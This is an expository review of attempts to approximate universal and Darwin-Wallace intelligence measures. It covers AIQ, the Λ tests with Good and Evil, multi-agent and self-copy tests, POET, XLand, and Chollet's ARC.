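Nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score or a Darwin-Wallace distribution exactly, so tests have to approximate them. Researchers tried three such tests in 2011 and 2012. Two approximate the universal approach, and their designers reached opposite conclusions about how well it works. In the third, researchers put several agents in the same small world to see how the presence of others affects their scores.

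### Random programs as environments

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness turned the Legg-Hutter score into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). A computer draws programs by the equivalent of coin tosses, which favours short ones without the need to compute K. It runs each program as an environment, and the AIQ is the agent's average reward over all the programs drawn. If several programs produce the same environment, they all add to its weight, whereas the Legg-Hutter formula counts only the shortest.

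This saves a great deal of computation. Finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test, the earlier test based on letter series, required running more than two trillion programs. However, AIQ testers never learn how complex an environment is, only the length of one program that produces it.

The reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight instructions, such as "move right" and "add one". Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. On each turn, the program can read the agent's recent actions and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The testers discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps on a turn. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. One bit of each program determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages a reward of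 0.

Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random chooses every action by chance.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is a simple form of Q-learning, a standard method that learns which action pays best in each situation.
- Q(λ) also gives credit to actions taken several turns before a reward.
- HLQ(λ) does the same and adjusts its own learning rate.
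- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures.

With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents' scores rose in exactly this order, as Legg and Veness had expected. Every agent except the much slower MC-AIXI played 10,000 sampled environments. With fewer turns, all the learners scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Simulating more futures consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but letting its model use more history seemed to stop helping at a depth of about eight.

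Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimated that environments of four bits or less would take up nearly all of a simplicity-weighted test. In the BF sample, programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40%, so most were longer. Legg and Veness found programs of under five symbols uninteresting, but many of 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them. The objection that the environments are trivial is therefore much weaker on this machine than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate suggests. The objection that they lack other agents still stands, because a 30-symbol program limited to 1,000 steps per turn might contain a simple opponent but could hardly contain an evolving population.

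Vadinský (2018) repeated the test in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. Freq and the versions of Q-learning scored much as before, but MC-AIXI's scores differed. Legg and Veness had reported that changing the number of symbols, and with it the number of available actions, did not change the overall pattern of results, but Vadinský found that the number of actions matters somewhat. The differences between agents' scores were also small, which may mean that the environments are too simple to separate them.

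A later result supports that suspicion. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two deep reinforcement learning methods, which use neural networks. Given enough training, both reached about the same maximum AIQ as Q-learning, a method from 1989, although the agents differed widely after short training. In *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) then tested a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

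Legg and Veness were encouraged that the first reference machine they tried produced a sensible ranking of the agents. But they tried no others apart from minor variants of it, so the AIQ experiments do not test Legg and Hutter's expectation that simple machines would mostly give similar results for capable agents.

### Good and Evil

The other two experiments use a class of environments called Λ (lambda). Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define it in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* as a set of cells joined by arrows, where each action follows one arrow out of the current cell. They avoided an ordinary grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction, which a programmer could also build into a machine.

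These tests reuse Good and Evil, the moving objects from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's grid world. Good leaves a positive reward wherever it goes, and Evil leaves a negative one. An agent collects any reward in its cell, and in most versions an uncollected reward halves at every step. Good and Evil follow the same kind of rule, so a random agent averages 0. The agent also never gets stuck in a heaven or hell.

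In the full definition, Good and Evil can run any program. In the experiments, both instead follow a random list of actions, such as 2, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, and repeat it forever. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) tested single agents for 10,000 steps in an eight-cell space with this list. A "trivial follower", which moves to Good's cell whenever Good is next to it, averaged close to 0.5. Q-learning reached about 0.625, and an "oracle" that knows Good's next move got about 0.83.

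Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action. Here a situation is the full arrangement of objects in the cells. After each action, the program updates the entry it used:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.05 × (reward + 0.35 × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 0.2, the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the next situation is 0.4, the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.247. At this rate, an entry needs about 14 updates to move halfway to a fixed target. The program also treats every arrangement as unrelated to every other, so if one distant object moves to a different cell, Q-learning has to start again with a new set of entries.

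### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tested Q-learning and 20 people aged 20 to 50 from a university department. Each person played seven environments of three to nine cells, for 350 steps in total, which the researchers expected to take about 20 minutes. Coloured squares represented the cells, and neutral symbols stood for Good and Evil, so players had to work out which was which. Q-learning then played the same 20 sets of environments.

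Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few people to conclude that the two are equal. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a Q-learning lead of 0.09 to a human lead of about 0.05, so a large human lead is unlikely on this test.

Both people and Q-learning tended to score lower on more complex patterns. The researchers estimated a pattern's complexity from its compressed size, and the correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. They suggest that people's results may depend less on complexity because people carry experience from one exercise to the next, while Q-learning starts each one afresh.

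Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They concluded that something was wrong with the test, and they considered several explanations:

- They had tuned Q-learning's settings for this kind of environment, trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each.
- The test was short. They doubted that a longer one would help people, though, since players already found some of the patterns very difficult, and Q-learning benefits from extra steps.
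- The weighting favoured simple patterns and left no room for rich interaction, social ability or the gradual build-up of knowledge. They thought this was probably the main problem.

In their later account of the test, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add that the spaces were small enough for Q-learning to handle with a table, and that nothing people learned in one exercise helped them in the next. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people.

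The last explanation on the list attributes more to the universal distribution than this experiment can show. The test used every size of space from three to nine cells exactly once and drew the connections between cells uniformly, so it resembled the universal distribution mainly in favouring short patterns. Rich interaction was impossible because the designers had given Good and Evil fixed lists of actions, and changing the weights would not have made them react to anyone. In the full version of Λ, Good and Evil could react in principle. But the same group found that programs sampled by simplicity were too unsophisticated to produce social behaviour, so the explanation may still be right.

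Both AIQ and Λ were judged by whether they reproduced a ranking the researchers already believed. AIQ passed and Λ failed. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis from the same project, states openly that differences in score should match the expected differences in intelligence. This check is reasonable for comparing a person with a lookup table, but it cannot help choose between two distributions when people disagree about which agent is more intelligent.

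### Six agents in nine cells

In 2012 Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested what happens when the environment contains other agents. They generated 100 environments of nine cells each, with patterns averaging about 100 actions. They used the oracle, the trivial follower, a random agent and three learners: Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning. SARSA updates its table using the action it takes next rather than the best one, and QV-learning keeps a second table that rates situations.

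When tested alone, the three learners scored close to the trivial follower, which averaged slightly above 0.5. Then all six agents competed in the same space, and agents in the same cell split its reward. The oracle still did well and the follower still earned a fair amount, but the learners did no better than the random agent. The random agent's score fell slightly below 0 because the others collected most of the positive rewards.

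The learners' low scores do not seem to be due to the oracle taking all the rewards. The follower had faced the same oracle and still collected rewards, and the learners stayed below 0.02 even when the researchers removed both the oracle and the follower. When the researchers also removed the random agent and extended the run to 100,000 steps, Q-learning and SARSA approached 0.2, and QV-learning reached about 0.1.

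Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the size of the learners' tables, and counting the possible arrangements supports them. Good and Evil never share a cell, so they can occupy 9 × 8 = 72 pairs of the nine cells. Each extra agent can be in any of the nine cells, which multiplies the number of possible arrangements by nine.

| Agents in the space | Possible arrangements | Steps | Steps per arrangement | Learners' average reward |
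| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One learner | 648 | 10,000 | 15 | Near 0.5 |
| Three learners | 52,488 | 100,000 | 1.9 | About 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Three learners and the random agent | 472,392 | 10,000 | 0.02 | Below 0.02 |
| All six | About 38 million | 10,000 | 0.0003 | About the same as the random agent |

The fourth column is only a rough guide to how much practice a learner gets, because some arrangements may never occur and each one needs a separate entry for every action. Still, the learners' rewards fall as the values in that column fall. In the two largest groups, a learner would almost always face an arrangement it had never seen.

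A random companion is particularly harmful because it keeps wandering into new cells and producing new arrangements. But the experiment does not isolate this effect, because the run without the random agent was also ten times as long.

Sharing also explains part of the drop in reward. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues use 1/6, or about 0.17, as the benchmark for an even share among six agents, so each competitor should not be expected to keep earning 0.5. The three learners that competed without the random agent together earned about 0.5, roughly what one had earned alone, although they took far longer to reach it. Sharing cannot explain the scores below 0.02, because the only other competitor in those cases was the random agent, which gained nothing either.

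### Cooperation and teams

The researchers also tried cooperation, in which every agent received the average of all the agents' rewards. With the random agent present, the learners did even worse than in competition. Each learner's reward depended mostly on what others did, so it was hard to tell which of its own actions had helped. Without the random agent, the learners did slightly better than in competition, and SARSA gained the most.

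In a final version, a team of two Q-learning agents played against a team of two SARSA agents, and neither team did significantly better. Within each team, one agent averaged about 0.13 and the other almost 0. The researchers had sorted each pair into a better and a worse performer before averaging, which produces a gap even between two equally good agents whose results vary by chance, so the gap doesn't by itself show a division of labour.

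### Did the test measure social intelligence?

In the 2012 study, adding agents made the test much harder for learners that use tables, but this does not show that the difficulty was social. A few lamps blinking at random would also have multiplied the number of possible arrangements, without requiring any social skill.

The clearest evidence is the trivial follower, which ignores the other agents yet beat three learners that observed all of them. A learner that left the other agents out of its table would have had 648 arrangements to deal with instead of millions, and it might well have scored higher. If so, these learners would have done better by ignoring the other agents, which is the opposite of what a social test should reward.

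To separate the two kinds of difficulty, a tester would have to keep the number of other agents fixed and change only their ability. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues changed both the number and the ability when they removed the oracle and the follower. They also found that scores still depended on the complexity of the environment, and that Q-learning and SARSA did very well in the simplest environments even with other agents present.

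The study also provides little evidence about the Darwin-Wallace distribution because the researchers picked the agents by hand, and no agent died or was replaced. They nevertheless infer that a single generation of the evolutionary process would make tasks much harder, since adding even dull companions does so. But a Darwin-Wallace population already has all its members at degree 0, before any selection. The experiment changed the number of agents, not the degree, so it doesn't show whether selection makes a test more demanding.

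The researchers also suggest that a social test might not need highly intelligent opponents, which would make finding capable opponents less urgent. This may be correct, but these results support it only if the learners failed for social reasons, and the researchers attribute the failure to the limits of the learners' lookup tables.

### Tests of newer systems

Tables are a poor stand-in for current AI because a neural network can apply what it learns in one arrangement to similar ones, so the ninefold growth would not necessarily make it fail. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues recommended repeating the experiment with learners of this kind and with people, who they guessed would cope where the tables had failed. No one appears to have rerun the 2012 experiment with deep reinforcement learning, language models or people, so its low scores don't indicate how a current system would do.

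In later work, *Measuring Universal Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems Using the Anytime Intelligence Test*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) measured groups of cooperating agents on tasks of varying complexity. They found that in some settings certain groups score much higher per agent than others. This comes close to testing how well one agent copes with unfamiliar agents, but it actually tests how well a group works together.

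Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gave twelve language models a new version of the C-test. The models had to continue sequences, such as the first letters of the chemical symbols in order of atomic number. A small language model serves as the reference machine, so common human knowledge counts as simple. On the 51 questions that passed every check, success fell steeply as estimated complexity rose (correlation −0.79). But the test contains only sequences, and Hernández-Orallo leaves games and other interactive tasks to future work.

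The closest modern test of agents among other agents comes from outside this tradition. In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) had eight language models play 928 games in groups of two to five. The five types of game involved forming coalitions, agreeing on a schedule, sharing a limited resource, eliminating rivals and guessing what number others would choose. In every round the models exchanged messages, predicted one another's moves and then acted.

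The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5 came first with 1603 and Mistral Small 3 came last with 1420. The gap is modest, since Mistral Small 3 did better than GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. A single overall rating for each model predicted with moderate success which of two models would do better, and using separate ratings for several skills hardly improved the predictions.

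Shoresh and colleagues also ran the same games without messages, a kind of control that the 2012 study lacked, and the differences between the models shrank considerably. This suggests that much of the difference came from the models' ability to deal with others through conversation, and not just from their skill at analysing the games. The researchers still chose the games by hand, so the ratings measure how these models perform in five social situations and leave open how much weight such situations should have in a definition of intelligence.

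## Can capable agents be put into a test without running evolution?

The eight language models that Shoresh and colleagues tested in 2026 could play one another, so the researchers did not need to evolve opponents. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had suggested building tests from existing agents as a practical substitute for their Darwin-Wallace distribution. A tester can also get capable opponents by copying the agent being tested, or by letting opponents and environments change while the agents learn.

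### A ladder of certified agents

The 2011 substitute for natural selection is artificial selection. A tester puts a first generation of agents into a shared environment without knowing how intelligent any of them is. Once each agent has a meaningful average reward, the tester keeps most of the best, removes most of the worst and adds some newcomers. The survivors count as "certified" at that level, and the next candidates have to cope with them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues see a resemblance to the Turing test, which also puts capable agents (people) into the test. But their procedure needs no language, and it could continue past human ability because each level draws on the best agents from the level below.

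A tester can enter any program that exists, including one that took years to train, whereas the Darwin-Wallace process can only get a capable program by drawing it whole at random. But the result depends on which agents people happen to enter, so two testers who start with different agents will build different ladders.

Alexander objects to filling the other places in a test at random, because random programs are almost never intelligent, and a generator that often produced intelligent ones would be nearly as hard to build as artificial general intelligence. This is a strong objection to sampling opponents but a weaker one to the ladder, where each level needs only agents about as good as those that already exist. It still limits the top of the ladder, because an agent far better than all its predecessors would win every game, and nobody could tell how much better it was.

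The 2011 paper suggests reintroducing strong agents that did badly among weak companions, but this could require a lot of extra testing. If a strong agent has a 20% chance of missing the cut at each of the first five levels, it survives all five with a probability of 0.8^5, or 33%. Two thirds of such agents would be gone before they met stronger companions, and the tester would have to keep them and test them again. Early mistakes also affect the other agents, because the agents that did best among weak companions become the opponents at the next level.

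Scores from different levels are easier to connect than scores from different Darwin-Wallace degrees, because different levels share some agents. GPT-5 was rated 1603 in the games of Shoresh and colleagues. If it stayed in the pool and a newcomer beat it 64% of the time, the newcomer's rating would be about 1703. This works only if the agents have a consistent order of strength.

### What makes a test social

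Adding agents does not guarantee that a test measures social ability. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo start from a general formula for social intelligence, slightly simplified here:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) Σ w(i) Σ w(l) × R(π, μ, i, l)

The first sum is over environments μ, the second is over the places i that agent π could take in each environment, and the third is over line-ups l, which are lists of agents for the other places. R is π's average reward, and the w's are weights. The Darwin-Wallace distribution is one way to choose the weights for environments and line-ups. The formula measures reward, so a generous, outgoing agent that earns little scores low on social intelligence even though it is sociable.

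They give an example of a test with two agents and no social behaviour. Each agent is alone in its own maze, and both receive the average of their two rewards. The rewards rise and fall together, yet neither agent can notice or influence the other. To rule out such cases, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define several properties that a tester can measure, including these:

- Action dependency is how much an agent's actions change when its companions change.
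- Reward dependency is how much its average reward changes.
- Anticipation is how much more it earns against a non-random opponent than against a random one.
- Grading is how often three agents, compared in pairs, fall into a consistent order.

The two mazes have reward dependency without action dependency. The same was true of the trivial follower in the 2012 experiments, which lost rewards to its companions but never reacted to them.

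Anticipation is the hardest of these to define. In matching pennies with rewards of 1 and −1, every agent averages 0 against a random opponent. A learner that notices an opponent alternating between heads and tails earns almost 1 per round, and the formula halves the difference between these two averages, which gives a benefit of 0.5. But because the formula uses each agent's best result over all available opponents, an agent that always plays heads and anticipates nothing also gets 0.5 if one of those opponents always lets heads win. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call the concept "very elusive" and offer their definition only as an approximation.

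Grading matters most for the ladder. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, testers have no good reason to certify one rather than another. If such cycles are rare, testers can rate agents meaningfully and fill later tests with highly rated ones.

*Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) adds requirements that apply to tests in general. A valid test covers all of social intelligence and as little else as possible. The paper recommends varied line-ups that include random agents, agents that follow fixed rules, learners and people, because a narrow set rewards specialists. A reliable test gives results close to the true value, and an efficient one does so quickly.

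Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define efficiency as reliability divided by time, where reliability is e^-error and error is the mean squared difference from the true value. This ratio is a poor guide on its own. If true scores lie between −1 and 1, a test that reports 0 for everyone has an error of at most 1 and therefore a reliability of at least 0.37. It takes almost no time, so it is more efficient than any serious test. A tester should first decide how much reliability is needed, then look for the fastest test that provides it. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also say that these properties are not enough to establish that a test is suitable.

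### A test that runs a copy of the test-taker

Including a capable opponent usually makes a test's program long. Alexander avoids this by letting the program run the agent being tested. He calls such tests extended, because their behavior can depend on what the agent would do in any situation. Agents can take these tests without being modified.

His deparametrization theorem applies this to any program F that takes an agent's code and produces a test, such as "play the video game Super Breakout with this agent as your partner". F describes infinitely many tests, one for each partner, and most tests with a capable partner are long. The theorem replaces them with a single extended test, F*, which is about as long as F. F* has a placeholder where F takes the partner's code, and the tester fills it with the code of whichever agent takes the test. Each agent a then gets exactly the score it would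 get in F(a). The proof requires only that scores depend on what programs compute, not on how they are written.

The partner's description has moved from the test to the agent. In the earlier example, a 200-bit game with a 1,000-bit opponent has a weight of 2^-1200. If calling a copy of the agent takes 20 bits, the weight rises to 2^-220. This removes nearly all of the penalty for including a capable opponent, but the weight is still only about 6 × 10^-67.

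Alexander's worked example is rock-paper-scissors. If an agent played an exact copy of itself that learned in the same way, neither side would have an advantage, and every agent would average 0. So after each move, his program trains the copy twice on what just happened, while the agent learns from it once. The whole test takes 10 or 20 lines of code.

An agent that always plays at random still averages 0 in this test, while a good learner might lose to its faster copy. Alexander replies that a good agent would not always play at random, because random play doesn't exploit weak opponents. That is a good reason to expect random players to do badly over many tests, but a random player could still rank above a good learner in this one.

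Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a general score. They keep the Legg-Hutter formula but sum over extended environments. One of their examples involves a tempting button, which is present in a quarter of all turns:

- If the button is there, the agent earns 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it.
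- If it isn't there, the environment checks what the agent would have done with a button. The agent earns −1 if it would have pushed and 1 if it wouldn't.

Always pushing earns an average of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and never pushing earns 0.5. Four standard learning programs averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 turns. They could observe that pushing raised their immediate reward, but not that their willingness to push lowered their reward elsewhere.

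In this framework, two agents can behave identically in every situation they could reach and still get different scores, because an environment can respond to what they would do after an action they never take. The Legg-Hutter score always gives such agents equal scores. Alexander and colleagues therefore present their score as a measure of self-reflection. This is partly relevant to social life, where people often respond to what they expect someone would do. But the button environment has no second agent with its own aims, and Alexander says he and his colleagues do not know how to separate the social extended environments from the rest.

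### Is it social to play against oneself?

Alexander argues that a copy of an agent can behave differently from the original, because agents respond to their whole history and not just to what they see now. This is a reply to the objection that an agent learns nothing about others by meeting itself. A program could give the copy the equivalent of 50 years of random experience before a game of chess, and the copy might then play so differently that the original would not recognise it. A test could also contain a community of copies, each with different training and so a different personality.

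He also thinks copies are fairer than any fixed opponent. If the standard opponent were a large neural network, the test would favour agents that are neural networks. By analogy, he argues that one could judge humans and Martians by how well they raise their own young, but nobody would judge a Martian by how well it raises a human baby.

The reply is convincing for agents that start out knowing little, since different training can turn two copies into very different players. It is less convincing for a language model that has done most of its training before the test. Giving its copy a different history in the prompt may change how the copy behaves, but the model and its copy still share the same knowledge and many blind spots.

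Shared habits are a bigger problem in cooperative games, where testing an agent with copies of itself can overstate how well it would do with other agents. Two copies that both keep left never collide, but either might collide with an agent that keeps right. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that cooperate with exact copies of themselves would lose their reason to cooperate if they were paired with a different agent.

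Copies also make scores hard to compare. All agents take the same test program, but a chess player that meets a copy of itself faces an opponent of its own strength, so the score shows only how an agent fares among its equals. This is close to what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted, which was to measure agents among others of similar intelligence, but it is not enough to rank those agents.

People cannot take these tests. Even a perfect genetic clone would lack the original person's lifetime of learning, as Alexander points out, so no tester could simulate what that person would do. The tests therefore cannot compare humans with machines, a comparison that Legg and Hutter's framework allows.

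### Opponents that improve with the learner

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a single-player game in which the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

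They use this to explain how AI researchers might avoid the "problem problem", the labour of inventing ever more environments for their agents. When agents learn together, each change in one agent's strategy gives the others a new task. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of tasks an autocurriculum. In self-play, for example, an agent trains against earlier versions of itself, so its opponent is rarely far too strong or far too weak.

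Malthusian reinforcement learning, one method they describe, comes close to the version of the Darwin-Wallace process that copies the current population. Groups of agents grow in proportion to their success, and the larger population then makes resources scarcer for everyone. But these agents also learn, so their abilities don't all have to be present at the start.

An autocurriculum can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with agents relearning the same strategies forever. Agents can forget how to beat old strategies, which then return. Successful self-play programs usually guard against this by training against many varied past opponents. Leibo and colleagues doubt that social interaction alone will produce enough variety, and suggest that humans escaped the cycles because culture preserves old discoveries.

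### Evolving the obstacle course

Changing opponents may not be enough if the game stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that no amount of competition at Go or wrestling will produce an agent that can write poetry or do philosophy. Their system therefore changes the environments, which can become richer over time, unlike those in the Darwin-Wallace process.

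POET trains a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses, starting with one flat course and one untrained neural network. It then repeats three steps:

1. It makes new courses by randomly changing the gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness of courses whose walkers already score at least 200. It admits a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and it prefers unusual courses.
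2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a walker if another does better there.

Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each, five times per course. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230, but the best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because they lose 100 points for falling. POET's walkers had evidently learned skills on easier courses that the new walkers did not learn through direct training.

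The comparison favours POET somewhat, because the researchers chose the courses from among those it had already solved. They acknowledge that open-ended methods are hard to compare because such methods do not aim at a target fixed in advance. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up paper, adds that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation. POET also involves no social interaction, since each walker crosses its course alone.

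### Generating games and players together

DeepMind's XLand varies the games and the other players as well. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), a task combines a simulated 3D world, a goal for each player, and the other players' policies. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The researchers calculate that such goals allow more than 10^37 different two-player games.

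XLand keeps a task for training only if the agent does better than a random player but has not yet mastered it. Training ran for five generations, and the best agent of each helped train the next and joined the pool of other players. Over time, the selected tasks included stronger opponents and more competitive games, although nobody had programmed the system to favour either.

| Result on the test tasks | After two generations | After five generations |
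| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks in which the agent earned any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score relative to the reference, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Score relative to the reference, median | 79% | 112% |

The reference is an estimate of the best achievable score, based on previously trained agents, so the final agent could exceed it. The agent earned nothing in 5% of tasks, but these were impossible for people too, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. In a separate experiment, removing task selection cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%.

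These results show a very broad ability within one kind of world. They are weaker evidence of an ability to deal with capable opponents. Of the seven other players used in the test, one never moved, one acted at random, and the rest had trained on simpler versions of the tasks.

### From a training method to a measure

Good training tasks change as the agent improves, but comparing different agents requires testing them on the same tasks. During training, Stooke and colleagues compared agents on a set of tasks that gained another player each generation. They recalculated the reference score each time, so a score of 80% in the third generation did not mean the same as 80% in the fifth. For their published results, they used a separate set of 11,746 tasks with the same seven players throughout.

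They also described each agent by 51 percentiles of its scores, from the worst result to the median, rather than by a single number. They called one agent better only if it was at least as good on all 51 and better on at least one, so some pairs of agents have no ranking. The percentiles still depend on which tasks are in the set, and the researchers chose a distribution of environments by including equal numbers of games at each level of competitiveness and balance.

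| Approach | What selection acts on | Source of new agents | Changes of environment | Comparability of scores between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin-Wallace distribution | Agents, through average reward | A simplicity-weighted draw or the current population | Random replacement | Comparable in theory if all settings match |
| Ladder of certified agents | Agents, through test results | Whatever people enter | The tester decides | Comparable if testers share agents and environments |
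| Copies of the tested agent | Nothing | The tested agent | The tester decides | Same program, but a different opponent for each agent |
| POET | Courses, and the walker paired with each | Training, and transfer between courses | Mutation of earlier courses | Not comparable, because each run invents its own courses |
| XLand | Tasks and agents | Further training, with earlier agents as teachers | Constant generation of new tasks | Comparable on the fixed test set only |

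A tester could combine the ladder with a training method by saving agents from several stages of training in a system like XLand and publishing them as standard opponents. Every new agent would then face the same opponents, from beginners to experts, without anyone repeating the training. The saved agents would share a training history and probably some weaknesses, so the tester would need to add agents from other sources. The tester would still have to decide how much a win against each opponent should count.

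## Would weighting by real tasks, human games or difficulty work better?

The universal and Darwin-Wallace distributions both start from programs rather than tasks people want done. Other researchers started from the tasks a designer has in mind, the regularities of the physical world, the knowledge humans are born with, or the games people play. Hernández-Orallo, who helped devise the Darwin-Wallace distribution, later turned to organising tasks by difficulty, and in 2026 he co-wrote a proposal to test AI on human games.

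### The tasks a designer has in mind

Ben Goertzel, who proposed the AGI preschool, finds Legg and Hutter's theory fascinating but doubts that it helps much with practical intelligence. He suspects that every system people can actually build will be very bad at the fully general problem. It then makes more sense to ask which goals and environments a system handles well. For a class of tasks C, he would multiply each task's simplicity by its degree of membership in C. In the notation of the Legg-Hutter score, this gives

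Υ(π, C) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × C(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here C(μ) is 1 if environment μ fully belongs to the class, 0 if it doesn't belong at all, and a value in between for doubtful cases.

Goertzel is most interested in environments from the everyday world, the part of the physical world that people can perceive and act on directly. He thinks this world has a lot of special structure, such as symmetry and patterns nested inside larger patterns, and that minds succeed because they are built to look for it. But nobody knows the distribution of everyday problems. In principle, one could start with the universal prior and update it on enormous amounts of real-world data. Goertzel doubts that collections of text or photographs would capture enough of the structure, so he recommends letting systems interact with the real world or an accurate simulation.

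The formula only works as intended if C excludes unwanted tasks almost completely. A 10-bit environment with a membership of 0.01 still has about 10,000 times the weight of a 30-bit environment that fully belongs. So whoever writes C makes most of the important decisions, and the rest depends on the choice of reference machine. Scores for different classes also aren't comparable. A cleaning robot and a theorem prover could each do well on the tasks their designers had in mind, but we couldn't use the two scores to judge which was more intelligent.

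### Programs that resemble the physical world

Hibbard wanted to avoid both a reference machine that favours one environment and equal weights that make every agent tie. His revised model uses an ordinary programming language, which may include a source of truly random numbers, and sets a minimum and maximum program length. It bans recursion and fixes the amount of memory in advance, so every environment has a finite number of states.

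Observations and actions in this model are numbers, so an agent can make predictions from similar values. Suppose turning a heater's dial from 4 to 5 raises the temperature from 19 to 20 degrees. An agent can guess that 6 will give about 21. If the settings and temperatures were unrelated symbols, the agent couldn't use the first two results to predict the third. The outputs of short programs that mix arithmetic with "if" statements usually change smoothly with their inputs, with occasional jumps, such as when a safety switch turns the heater off at 8.

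He leaves the size limits and the exact weights open, and both matter a lot. If all programs up to a maximum length had equal weight and the language had 50 symbols, about 98% of the programs would have the maximum length, so the upper limit would set the size of nearly every environment. A tester could avoid this by first dividing the weight among lengths, much as Hibbard did with numbers of states in his earlier finite model.

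This is probably the easiest formal proposal to put into practice, since a tester can generate and run such programs. It is only slightly anthropocentric, because numbers suit the physics of our world and not just human interests. But it does nothing to make other agents common.

### Learning relative to what humans are born with

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring skill at all. Skill can come from intelligence, but a developer can also produce it with built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a table that stores situations from a video game with a good action for each, and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game but would be useless at anything else.

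Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has seen. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The Legg-Hutter score doesn't correct for prior knowledge or practice, so an agent that comes with memorised answers for the simplest environments gets full credit for them.

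The definition still needs a range of tasks, and Chollet thinks they have to be tasks relevant to humans. He argues that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, which resembles navigation, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but not in four. Since no intelligence covers everything, a measure needs a stated scope, and he thinks human-relevant tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess for now. He therefore calls a human frame of reference "necessary" and explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale.

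To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet would assume only the knowledge that humans seem to be born with. He takes his list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge:

- The world contains objects that persist, move as wholes and act on one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
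- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The test-taker is assumed to have a concept of other agents, but the test includes none, so no opponent responds to what the test-taker does.

Chollet's correction for prior knowledge improves on counting rewards, but it is hard to apply to current systems. He says systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take the test. A language model has read far more than any child, and there is no agreed way to correct for that. His formal framework also relies on a fixed universal Turing machine, so it doesn't avoid the need for a reference machine either.

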